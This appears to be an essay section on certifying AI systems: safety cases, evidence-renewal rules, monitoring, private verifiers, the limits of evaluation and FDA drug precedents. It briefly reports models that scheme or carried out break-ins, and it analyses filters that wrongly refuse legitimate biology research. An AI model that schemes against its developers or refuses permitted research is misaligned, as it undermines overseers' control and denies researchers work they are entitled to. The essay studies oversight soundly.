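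*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument about certificates more directly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can usually start from a specification of what the system should do, and after validation the safety case stays much the same until the next design change or certification cycle. AI developers, by contrast, learn what a model can do only after training it. An AI system may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

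Lee, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that older methods already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change in operation. They think that with AI, more remains unknown when the first safety argument is complete, and they conclude that developers have to keep renewing the evidence. They also contrast aircraft software, which is frozen after certification, with AI systems, which "evolve continuously", but that contrast does not apply to AI systems that are frozen too.

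### Where the argument is weak

The case for ongoing certification is weakest for a locked model used on a narrow task. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has a known and, by definition, fixed version. A chemistry laboratory might use such a model only to predict how well certain compounds dissolve. The developer could not update the laboratory's copy, and the copy would not learn. If the software accepted only a chemical structure and returned only a number, hidden abilities would hardly matter either.

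The main remaining danger is that somebody will use the model on compounds unlike those in the original test. Requiring the laboratory to retest the model first would address most of that danger, and an annual renewal would add little. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) objects that fixed systems are not a safer alternative, because they either get worse as conditions change or need people to intervene. This objection is strong for a hospital, where patients and treatments change, but much weaker for solubility, because the way a compound dissolves does not change from year to year.

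Renewal also has drawbacks that are missing from this argument. A hospital whose dosing system lost its certificate because of late paperwork might have to return to a slower or less accurate method. Whether approval should lapse depends on whether relying on an old certificate would do more harm than losing a system that still works. And if assessors have no better test than they had the first time, renewal updates the certificate's date but adds hardly any new evidence that the system is safe.

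The same facts about change support a stricter first test when the harm would be irreversible. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult even to collect data about use when people run open-weight models on their own hardware. If such a model's certificate lapsed, every copy would still work.

A regulator who expects a model to become more useful to attackers after release therefore has to allow for that beforehand. Goemans and colleagues describe a standard for doing so, which some developers have begun to use. Under it, evaluators ask what someone with given resources could get the model to do over a given period, so the test can include tools and methods that are likely to appear later. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer could foresee everything users might eventually do with a model. If nobody can recall the model's weights, that doubt is a reason to leave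 a wide margin of safety in the first test.

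## What an ongoing certification regime would involve

Ongoing certification starts with a record of exactly what the certificate covers, because without one nobody can tell when the certificate should lapse. Much of the later work consists of comparing the system in use with the system described in that record.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out unusually detailed rules for doing this. Srivastava is an independent researcher, and the rules have not yet been tested in practice. The paper's only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. Still, the rules are specific enough to show where a regime for scientific AI would have difficulty.

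### The working parts

The assessor first specifies the configuration being certified. Srivastava's record covers every part of it, including its memory and monitoring. Without such a record, reviewers may not know which parts of a system a safety claim covers. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it.

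The certificate also has to state who may use the system, where and for what. DeepMind's argument applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant DeepMind's own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A certificate for a chemistry agent could be much narrower. It might allow trained staff at one laboratory to plan reactions with the agent, but not to connect it to a robot.

Each claim on the certificate then needs evidence with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. For example, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests depends on the model and its prompts, while a fire drill depends on neither. Under Srivastava's rules, a certificate cannot outlast the evidence it relies on. If the list of dependencies is blank, the evidence needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so an assessor gains nothing by leaving it blank.

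The evidence also has to be strong enough for the claim. If a safeguard blocks all *n* attempts in a test, the assessor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 29 attempts, this is just under 10%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 attempts, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those in real use. That may be reasonable for a laboratory's ordinary orders, but it is less so for attacks, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

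When a component changes, two things determine what happens to each piece of evidence: how much the evidence depends on that component, and how big the change is. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

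In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing certificate until a set deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system more authority. Invalid evidence no longer counts. Regulators already sort changes in simpler ways. The FDA uses change control plans for medical devices, and nuclear rules specify which changes an operator can make without approval.

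Somebody has to decide which changes are minor, and a company that wants to ship an update has a reason to classify it as minor. Many minor changes can also add up to a large one. Srivastava's rules do not model this cumulative change, and leave each organisation to set its own limit on it.

Some events should trigger a re-evaluation even if nobody has updated the model. Barrett and colleagues list jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. DeepMind set only an informal time limit on its safety argument, saying it would also hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that the company would spend those months trying to improve abilities, such as planning, that could undermine the argument. They want the limits of a safety case to include measurable thresholds, so that people can tell when it no longer applies.

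Monitoring has to detect such events, and in biology, checking each answer separately may not be enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* points out that an agent could follow a dangerous plan through steps that are each harmless alone, such as retrieving a paper, comparing a sequence and suggesting an experiment. It recommends recording the agent's original objective, each revision of its plan, its tool use, its requests for more access, and every human approval or override. These records can contain confidential research, so it also calls for limits on how long organisations keep them and who can read them.

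How closely to monitor a system depends on the harm it could cause. Srivastava's strictest tier covers serious harms where the safeguards are weak, the evidence is out of date or detection may come too late. Staff check the warning signs daily, review them weekly and retest the safeguards monthly, and the certificate lasts at most 90 days. In the lightest tier, staff check the signs monthly, review them and retest the safeguards once a year, and the certificate can last a year. Srivastava offers these intervals as illustrations and does not base them on data.

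Detecting a failure helps only if somebody can act on it. If monitoring detects 90% of failures, staff respond in time to half of those, and their response works 80% of the time, they contain only 36% of failures (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). For the same reason, Srivastava gives no credit for human oversight until somebody has planted errors in a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers must also have the power to block or reverse the action.

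After an incident, the organisation has to reproduce the failure, contain it, fix it and verify the fix. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, people who didn't make the fix must verify it. The organisation must also change its evaluation, for instance by adding a test or discarding old evidence. Otherwise the next system could fail in the same way and still pass.

The certifier can respond to bad results by restricting, suspending or withdrawing the certificate. A restriction has to block the route to harm. Limiting a faulty system to 5% of requests would make harm less frequent, but each of those requests would be as dangerous as before. Srivastava therefore requires a tested safeguard outside the model to keep any unresolved serious danger from reaching people. If serious harm has already happened, the default is to stop the system until somebody has reviewed it.

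### How the main designs differ

The main designs for ongoing certification differ in what they keep up to date. Dynamic certification revises the list of things a system may do. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator approve particular uses in particular settings, then add others as evidence accumulates. A regulator might first approve a drone for daytime flights in the countryside, then add night flights or busier areas if it flew safely. The regulator could also remove permissions if the drone's performance got worse.

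The tests also move in stages, from simulations to controlled real-world settings and then to ordinary use. In the controlled settings, engineers deliberately create situations likely to make the system fail. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this staged approach with how regulators approve new medicines, usually for narrow uses at first.

Dynamic certification handles the risk of errors better than the risk of misuse. A drone that flies badly over fields will probably crash in a field, so the regulator can learn from the failure with little harm done. The regulator would learn little about what an attacker could do with an AI system from a year of responsible use by vetted biologists. Gradual approval also requires that someone can revoke permissions, so it does not suit models with published weights.

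Continuous auditing keeps the measurements up to date. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a method from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, the organisation first identifies the risks, turns them into measurable requirements and sets up the monitoring. As the organisation builds and runs the model, software automatically collects evidence, including the model's data sets, parameters and scores for performance and robustness. External auditors can assess this evidence through a shared interface. They report to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

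Fraunhofer FOKUS wants to close the six-to-twelve-month gap between traditional audits. Its account describes how its method works, but not how well it has performed. The method should be easiest to use when one organisation both builds and runs the model, because a laboratory that rents a language model cannot show an auditor the training data or parameters. An up-to-date accuracy score also provides no evidence about misuse.

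Dynamic safety cases keep the argument that a system is safe up to date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe a design by Cârlan and colleagues that links the claims in a safety case to live measurements. Suppose a laboratory claims that its staff can stop any robot within two minutes. If the latest drill took five minutes, the link would show which part of the argument had failed. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template about cyberattacks, so it still needs to be tested in a scientific setting.

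Robotics engineers have already developed ways to complete or check parts of a safety argument while a system is operating. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) uses the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that can reconfigure itself. The engineers leave part of the safety argument blank. When the vehicle's software selects a new configuration, it completes the argument by generating evidence that the configuration meets three requirements. In *ACCESS* (2024), engineers choose which parts of a safety argument to check automatically during operation, and the checking software is not allowed to control the system. Both methods need requirements precise enough for software to check, and nobody has a comparably precise test for whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

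*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on the moment of release. In older safety-critical industries, engineers begin the safety case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers more often argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous abilities. In aerospace, successful tests are only one part of an argument that relies on engineering decisions throughout development.

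Feakins and colleagues would have a safety case for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include evidence about the training data, the safeguards at release and the monitoring afterwards. They also warn about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to justify a decision they have already made. Regular updates would not fix that. A laboratory that buys access to a model would also have to rely on the developer for most of the evidence about training.

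Unlike these designs, R-BED treats each piece of evidence separately, so one change need not reopen the whole argument. In the refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence that a safeguard stops excessive refunds. Evidence from a drill that measures how quickly staff detect problems remains valid because it does not depend on the model. But Srivastava chose the dependencies to produce the intended results, so the example cannot show whether evidence about real systems can be separated this easily.

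A certifier could combine these designs by keeping a list of permitted uses, supporting each one with a safety case and using Srivastava's rules to decide what to retest. People would still have to do much of the checking. Barrett and colleagues needed six reviewers, working about one day a week for three months, to complete one round of review of DeepMind's safety case. That was about four person-months of work, with little involvement from DeepMind. Four such reviews a year would take about 16 person-months, and each would last longer than the seven weeks that the median leader in Epoch AI's index stayed on top.

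### Tamper-evident records of biological design

Monitors and investigators need records they can trust. In biological design, each tool usually keeps its own records, and people can alter them later. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes a shared log that would work across tools and reveal tampering.

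Records would go into a log that people could add to but not erase. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if somebody changed an old entry, its code would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A secret key held in the computer's hardware would sign the records, tying them to a particular machine.

Companies that make DNA to order would be among the main users. They screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. *Risky Business*, by NTI (a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats), explains that this often fails to give a clear answer when a design is unlike anything in nature. The company then has to question the customer, which can be slow and expensive, or fill the order without knowing enough about it. NTI (2025) proposes that designers send a design's history and intended use with its sequence. RAND's log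 would make it harder to rewrite that history.

Logging would not stop someone from entering a false purpose. A person who ran an open-weight design tool on their own computer could also switch it off, although a DNA company might treat a missing log as a reason to ask questions.

Berke and colleagues say that the necessary technology is mature and already works in other fields. They see three larger obstacles: no governing body exists to operate the shared system, compliance would burden some researchers more than others, and institutions lack the capacity to review the records and act on them. The shortage of reviewers matters most for ongoing certification, because even a perfect log doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it. Berke and colleagues recommend that policymakers design the governance before anyone invests further in the technology, and they want DNA companies to try a voluntary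 version.

### A protein-design assistant over one year

Suppose a biotechnology company has an AI assistant that designs proteins and sends them to a remote laboratory, where robots make and test them. In January, an independent certifier approves the assistant for use by 40 trained engineers who develop industrial enzymes. The example follows Srivastava's default rules but also counts the users as a component that can change. The certificate relies on five pieces of evidence, which depend on the model, tools and users to different degrees.

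| Evidence | Base model | Design tools | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test: do the proteins work as predicted? | Critical | Critical | Relevant |
| Misuse test: how much could the assistant help someone who wanted to do harm? | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Screening test: does the laboratory's software reject dangerous sequences? | Peripheral | Relevant | Peripheral |
| Staff test: do laboratory staff notice errors planted in the orders? | Relevant | Peripheral | Relevant |
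| Emergency drill: can staff stop the robots in time? | None | None | None |

The emergency drill depends on the robots' control software and the staff on duty, neither of which changes during the year.

In March, the developer of the base model announces that it will withdraw the old version in 60 days. The new version is a major change, so the existing accuracy and misuse results don't apply to it. The laboratory also repeats the staff test, because mistakes may be harder to spot when a better model explains them more convincingly. The engineers keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the developer had replaced the model without notice, the company would have had to stop sending designs to the laboratory as soon as it found out.

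In June, the company adds a tool that can design proteins unlike any found in nature. Its safety officer classes this as a minor change because the assistant's permissions stay the same. The company repeats the accuracy and misuse tests, but the screening test needs only a review, and the reviewer approves it because the screening software has not changed. The certifier renews the certificate that month, when it is due under Srivastava's default of at most 180 days for severe risks with well-tested safeguards.

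In September, the company wants to open the assistant to students at 20 universities. The misuse test assumed trained employees known to the company, so it does not cover students. The students have to wait for new tests, while the engineers continue under the existing certificate. A certifier who preferred dynamic certification might first let the students create designs on a computer, and consider laboratory access later.

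The students pass their tests and start work. In November, one of them uses the new tool to design a protein, and the screening software cannot determine whether it is dangerous. Laboratory staff fill the order without asking questions. A biologist later notices that the protein might act as a toxin, and the laboratory destroys it before anyone is harmed. Investigators find that the screening test included only sequences close to natural ones.

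| Event | Evidence that survives | What the assessors test again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: new base model | Emergency drill; screening test, after a review | Accuracy, misuse and staff tests | The certifier, before the switch |
| June: new design tool | Emergency drill and staff test; screening test, after a review | Accuracy and misuse tests | The company's safety officer classes the change; the certifier renews the certificate |
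| September: student users | Everything for the engineers; for the students, the emergency drill and, after a review, the screening test | Accuracy, misuse and staff tests, with students | The certifier, before students get access |
| November: incident | Emergency drill and accuracy test | Screening test, with designs unlike natural proteins; staff test, with unclear screening results; misuse test, which had assumed that screening worked | The certifier suspends laboratory orders for such designs, then decides whether to restore them |

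Everybody followed the rules in June, but the problem still went undetected. The company had recorded the screening evidence's dependence on the design tools as "relevant" when it was critical, and had underestimated the size of the change. Repeating every test in June would not have helped either, because the old screening test contained no sequences of the new kind. Somebody needed to think about what the new tool could do and write a new test for it.

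### What exists in practice

Engineers in fields other than AI have long maintained safety cases for a system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues trace these safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation. DeepMind has written a safety case for an advanced AI model, but Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

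Parts of the monitoring are also in practical use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, which tracks how medical imaging AI performs at multiple healthcare facilities, and SMIRK, an automotive project that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Such monitoring can supply evidence for renewing a certificate, but it may be unclear which claim a warning affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for checking autonomous systems in operation are generally not strongly linked to test results from the design stage.

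The parts that would determine when an AI certificate lapses are the least tested. RAND's shared log and the version of dynamic certification that Bakirtzis and colleagues describe are both proposals. Srivastava has released a short program that applies the rules for invalidating evidence to the refund example, but has not built those rules into the public R-BED software.

Researchers also lack an agreed method for revising a safety argument after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for work on when and how developers should do so. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled by AI, still lists updating safety arguments as a problem that needs research. It is also uncertain whether teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost, and whether doing so ever changes a decision. Srivastava proposes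 a study of both questions, but nobody has run it.

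## The case against relying on either kind of certificate

A strict first test and a renewable certificate both need a definition of "safe", a trustworthy assessor, and tests that can show whether a system meets the definition. Critics doubt that any of these exists yet. Most still want some oversight, and some would accept a certificate for something other than a model.

### Nobody has defined "safe"

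In July 2026, after US export controls had led Anthropic to take its Claude Fable model offline for several weeks, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody knew what had made the newest models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato said officials had evaluated the models, kept them off the market and then let them return. The tests were officially voluntary, but a company that refused them would probably face retaliation, so Cato called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". An unwritten standard is also much harder to appeal against than a formal refusal.

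A month earlier, Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* had predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model, because they had no way of recognising a safe one. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, doubted that a hurried standard would help, since one written that month might be irrelevant by September. He also complained that each week of delay cuts into the few months in which a developer can recover the cost of training. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had reason to share this complaint because it was then restricting its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his job there as building a policy team. He disclosed his connection to OpenAI and said the essay did not represent its view.

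The free-market R Street Institute's 2023 paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* contrasts auditing an algorithm with auditing accounts, where the numbers either add up or they don't. An algorithm's auditor has to weigh safety against accuracy, privacy and other values, and scientific evidence cannot determine which matters most. For example, a filter that blocks more questions about viruses may prevent more misuse but also delay more vaccine research. Experiments could measure both effects, but they couldn't determine how much delay to accept.

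The best reply is to write the missing definition. Cato dislikes drug-style approval but concedes that such approval ties decisions to specific risks and gives companies some predictability. It wants Congress to create a system with clear limits that covers only significant risks. Its complaint is therefore mostly about secret and improvised vetting, and a certificate with published requirements would address much of it.

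Certification does involve value judgements, as R Street says, but so does every drug approval. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree with R Street about the judgements but draw the opposite conclusion, that elected governments should make them because otherwise AI companies will. The problem is also smaller for narrow systems. How accurately a model predicted the level of a drug in patients' blood is a question of fact, and only the acceptable error is a matter of judgement. R Street itself would have existing agencies assess each use of AI separately, which is compatible with certifying a diagnostic program.

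Ball proposes certifying the company instead. Licensed private auditors would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework. These checks would still work if models began to change every hour or differ from one user to the next. Ball accepts that companies would at first be judged by their own rules, but thinks companies currently write the best rules and that auditors would learn how to improve them. This certificate would be of limited use to a drug company, since a well-run developer can still sell a model that predicts doses badly.

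Ball also argues that people can learn what good safety looks like only from real-world use. This is persuasive for errors that somebody can notice and correct, but much less so for a model that might help start an epidemic, because people would learn too late. A limited release would provide some of the same lessons at lower risk, as long as the developer could withdraw access.

Even a voluntary certificate could become mandatory in practice. Ball expects that few large corporations would use models from uncertified developers, and that these developers would struggle to get insurance. He sees this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to keep their certificates. The same pressure would be less welcome to a small laboratory if research funders also began to ask for the certificate.

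### Certifiers who need their clients' business

Even with a good standard, somebody has to check that developers meet it. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of several break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. They want the government to license private independent verification organizations to do the checking.

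Hadfield and Clark describe how such a market would work. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Each developer must hire one but may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on leniency, because the government can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that misses the target. For biological weapons, a panel of experts would license red-teaming companies. The panel would ask whether a company's pass justified high confidence that even the best attacks known could not get useful weapons advice from a model.

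Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, and Gillian Hadfield advises it. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire one of the regulators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property. California has passed a law based on independent verification, SB 813, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*.

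Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks these verifiers would behave as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies were also certified by the government. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Strict agencies lost business immediately, while lenient ones were penalized only about a decade later, and never heavily enough to threaten their survival.

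Buyers often push back against lax inspection. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire checks because they don't want it to burn down. But Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lenient verifier, since they would get more useful features and not bear all of the risk. A biology laboratory might well prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even though everybody shares the danger of an epidemic.

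Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but they blame a lack of oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised their ratings. The agencies were certified, as Scholl points out, but a regulator can approve a firm and then never check its work, so certifiers need ongoing certification too.

How a government could check private certifiers depends on the type of harm. For car crashes, it can compare how many each private regulator's clients have. That wouldn't work for epidemics caused with the help of AI, because even a careless certifier would have a clean record until the first epidemic happened. The government could instead give every certifier a model with a planted weakness and see which ones find it. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would test a private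 regulator's procedures by trying to break into the drones' algorithms or data.

A simpler remedy would be to assign certifiers at random, so that developers could not shop around. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition meant to improve the science of testing. But Hadfield and Clark themselves say that developers would compare regulators on cost and efficiency, so the competition might mostly have produced cheaper tests. In that case, random assignment would sacrifice less than Scholl fears. Anthropic has proposed pooled funding, which would also weaken the link between a certifier's income and any one client.

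There may be too few developers to support a market for certification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five and suggests that the government might assess them faster and more independently. If five certifiers shared five developers, each would have one client on average and could go out of business by refusing to certify it. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

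Another option is to make developers buy liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an insurer would assess risk more honestly because its own money would be at stake. Freedman and Hadfield reply that insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment they can use to price catastrophic risk. Insurers would therefore still need good evaluators. A severe epidemic could also cost far more than any insurer could pay.

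A lenient certificate could be worse than none if it protected the developer in court. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

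### Tests too weak to support a certificate

Some of the most serious doubts come from AI evaluators. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, says nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together.

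Reuel's point puts a certifier of scientific AI in a difficult position. The certificate should cover the whole automated laboratory, because the model is too small a part of the system, but the measurements for the laboratory would be worse than those for the model alone.

Evaluators can also be short of time and dependent on the developers whose models they test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power. Ending payments from developers would not fully solve this, because evaluators would still need access to the models. METR, an evaluation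 nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Weak tests still have some value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that their results are among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Even a short test can also reveal a danger. If SecureBio had found in four days that a model gave detailed help with a weapon, the short testing time would have been no reason to ignore the result.

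A pass is harder to use. After four days of testing, an evaluator can honestly report which tasks the model attempted and where it failed, but hospitals, funders and courts may rely on a certificate without reading that report. One solution is to narrow what the certificate covers, for instance by naming the dangers tested and the time spent on each. Another is to improve the testing conditions. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. A regulator with a veto could reject a four-day evaluation.

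The evaluators were mostly discussing general-purpose models. Their doubts apply much less to a locked program that reads X-rays.

### What certification costs researchers

Much of the work of certification is the same for small and large organisations. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Suppose a university group of four people published a protein model and had to spend that much time on certification twice a year. This would take eight of its 48 person-months, or a sixth of its working time. A company with 1,000 researchers would spend less than 0.1% of their time on the same work. Most university models are simpler than DeepMind's, so certifying them might take less time, but it would still take a larger share of a small group's time than of a large company's.

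The company can also pay for renewals out of sales. A university group often gives its model away, and by the second renewal the grant may have ended and the student who trained the model may have left. If nobody else took responsibility for the model, its certificate would lapse for lack of money, even if the model was as safe as before.

R Street predicted in 2023 that large companies would benefit from rules that raised their rivals' costs, and that a new regulator would probably put open-source models at a disadvantage. It offered no evidence from research groups. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by limiting who needs a certificate. AI Frontiers notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require only the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. But the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would deliberately cover some smaller models trained on sensitive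 pathogen data. A government that wants those models tested repeatedly could pay for the tests itself.

Monitoring also puts confidential information at risk. A scientist's questions to a model can reveal an unpublished idea, a compound that a company has not yet patented or details about patients. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that automatically samples a bank's transactions. A certifier doing the same in drug development might see questions from several competing companies. Software could read the questions first and pass only suspicious ones to a person, but it would probably also flag many legitimate ones, such as how a virus escapes the immune system.

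Attackers are rare, so most of the people a monitor stops will be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of a million biology questions come from attackers, and that a filter catches nine of them but also blocks 1% of the legitimate questions. It would block about 10,000 legitimate questions to stop nine dangerous ones. That might be worth it if one of the nine could have led to an epidemic. But most of the legitimate questions it blocked would come from people who study dangerous pathogens, since their questions look most like an attacker's.

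There is little evidence on how often models wrongly refuse biology requests. Lee, Worland and colleagues met frequent refusals from some models in their tests with biological tools. The requests came from researchers running an evaluation, so at least some of those refusals were probably mistaken. But the test questions were not a sample of everyday laboratory work, so they cannot show how often mistaken refusals happen there. Cato reports that Claude Fable returned with safeguards that switch users to weaker models more often, and Ball found some of its original safeguards extremely restrictive, but neither counted refused biology requests.

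To measure the rate properly, biologists would have to examine a sample of real requests that a filter had blocked, which would bring back the confidentiality problem. Researchers could volunteer their own blocked requests, but those with secrets to protect would be the least likely to. Developers could also give vetted scientists a less restricted version, but this would help a virologist at a well-known institute more than a student at a university the developer had never heard of.

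### Which kind of certificate is more exposed

The lack of a definition of safety is a problem for both kinds of certificate, but more so for one-time certification. A regulator that chooses the wrong standard can correct it at the next renewal under ongoing certification, but under one-time certification, models that passed the wrong standard keep their certificates. R Street's warning that many audits would be obsolete before they were finished applies to both, because a renewal that takes as long as the first audit will also be out of date.

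Both kinds of certificate also create a conflict of interest when the developer pays the certifier, and renewals could make it worse. A certifier who expects ten years of fees has more to lose by failing a developer than one hired for a single test. But a renewal can expose an earlier certifier's mistake if the rules require the developer to hire a different certifier.

Weak tests undermine one-time certification most, particularly for models with published weights. Ongoing certification can draw on monitoring and incident reports as well as tests, but it is difficult because it needs so many tests. According to NPR, only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and a team that spent 20 business days on each evaluation could complete about 12 a year.

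The burden on researchers is mainly an argument against ongoing certification, since a one-time certificate requires no renewals or monitoring of queries. But an initial test that is too strict can also harm researchers by keeping a useful model from all of them.

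## Do approved products behave differently in use? Medicines and medical devices

Medicine has the longest record of what happens to products after a regulator approves them. In a 2017 JAMA study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one significant safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The researchers counted 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals from sale. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's account of the study for ecancer.

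Only three of the 222 drugs left the market over safety, so the FDA's decisions to allow sale mostly held up. The agency kept learning how doctors should use the drugs and which patients should avoid them. The molecules stayed the same throughout, so none of this was drift. People can also discover unexpected behavior in an AI system after approving it, but the system itself can change too.

Drug trials miss these harms because they are too small and too short. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^1000), yet there would be about 100 cases among a million users. If the damage takes a year to appear, a six-month trial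 will miss it however many patients it enrols.

Renewal at a fixed date would not have revealed most of these problems sooner. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an earlier study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction and half came later. A single renewal at five years would have been too early for most of the warnings. Regulators learned of the dangers from reports and further studies, which can arrive at any time.

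Accelerated approval of drugs does resemble a certificate that its holder must keep current. The FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but the company must confirm the benefit later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The first approval became a full one for 33 of them and ended in withdrawal for 11, while 8 were still waiting. So 44 of the 52 had reached a decision. By contrast, the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had left most of their promised follow-up studies unfulfilled after five years. This contrast is consistent with companies finishing studies more often when an approval depends on them, though the two groups differ in many ways, including how long researchers followed them.

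Drugs approved on less evidence also had more safety problems discovered later. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs (69%), and the first action came after a median of 2.2 years. These actions include ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs would qualify under their narrower measure. Downing and colleagues made a fairer comparison, and they also found more safety events among drugs with accelerated approval.

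### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This does not require a prospective test on people. The record of AI devices is therefore better evidence of what happens after a fairly lenient first check than after a strict one.

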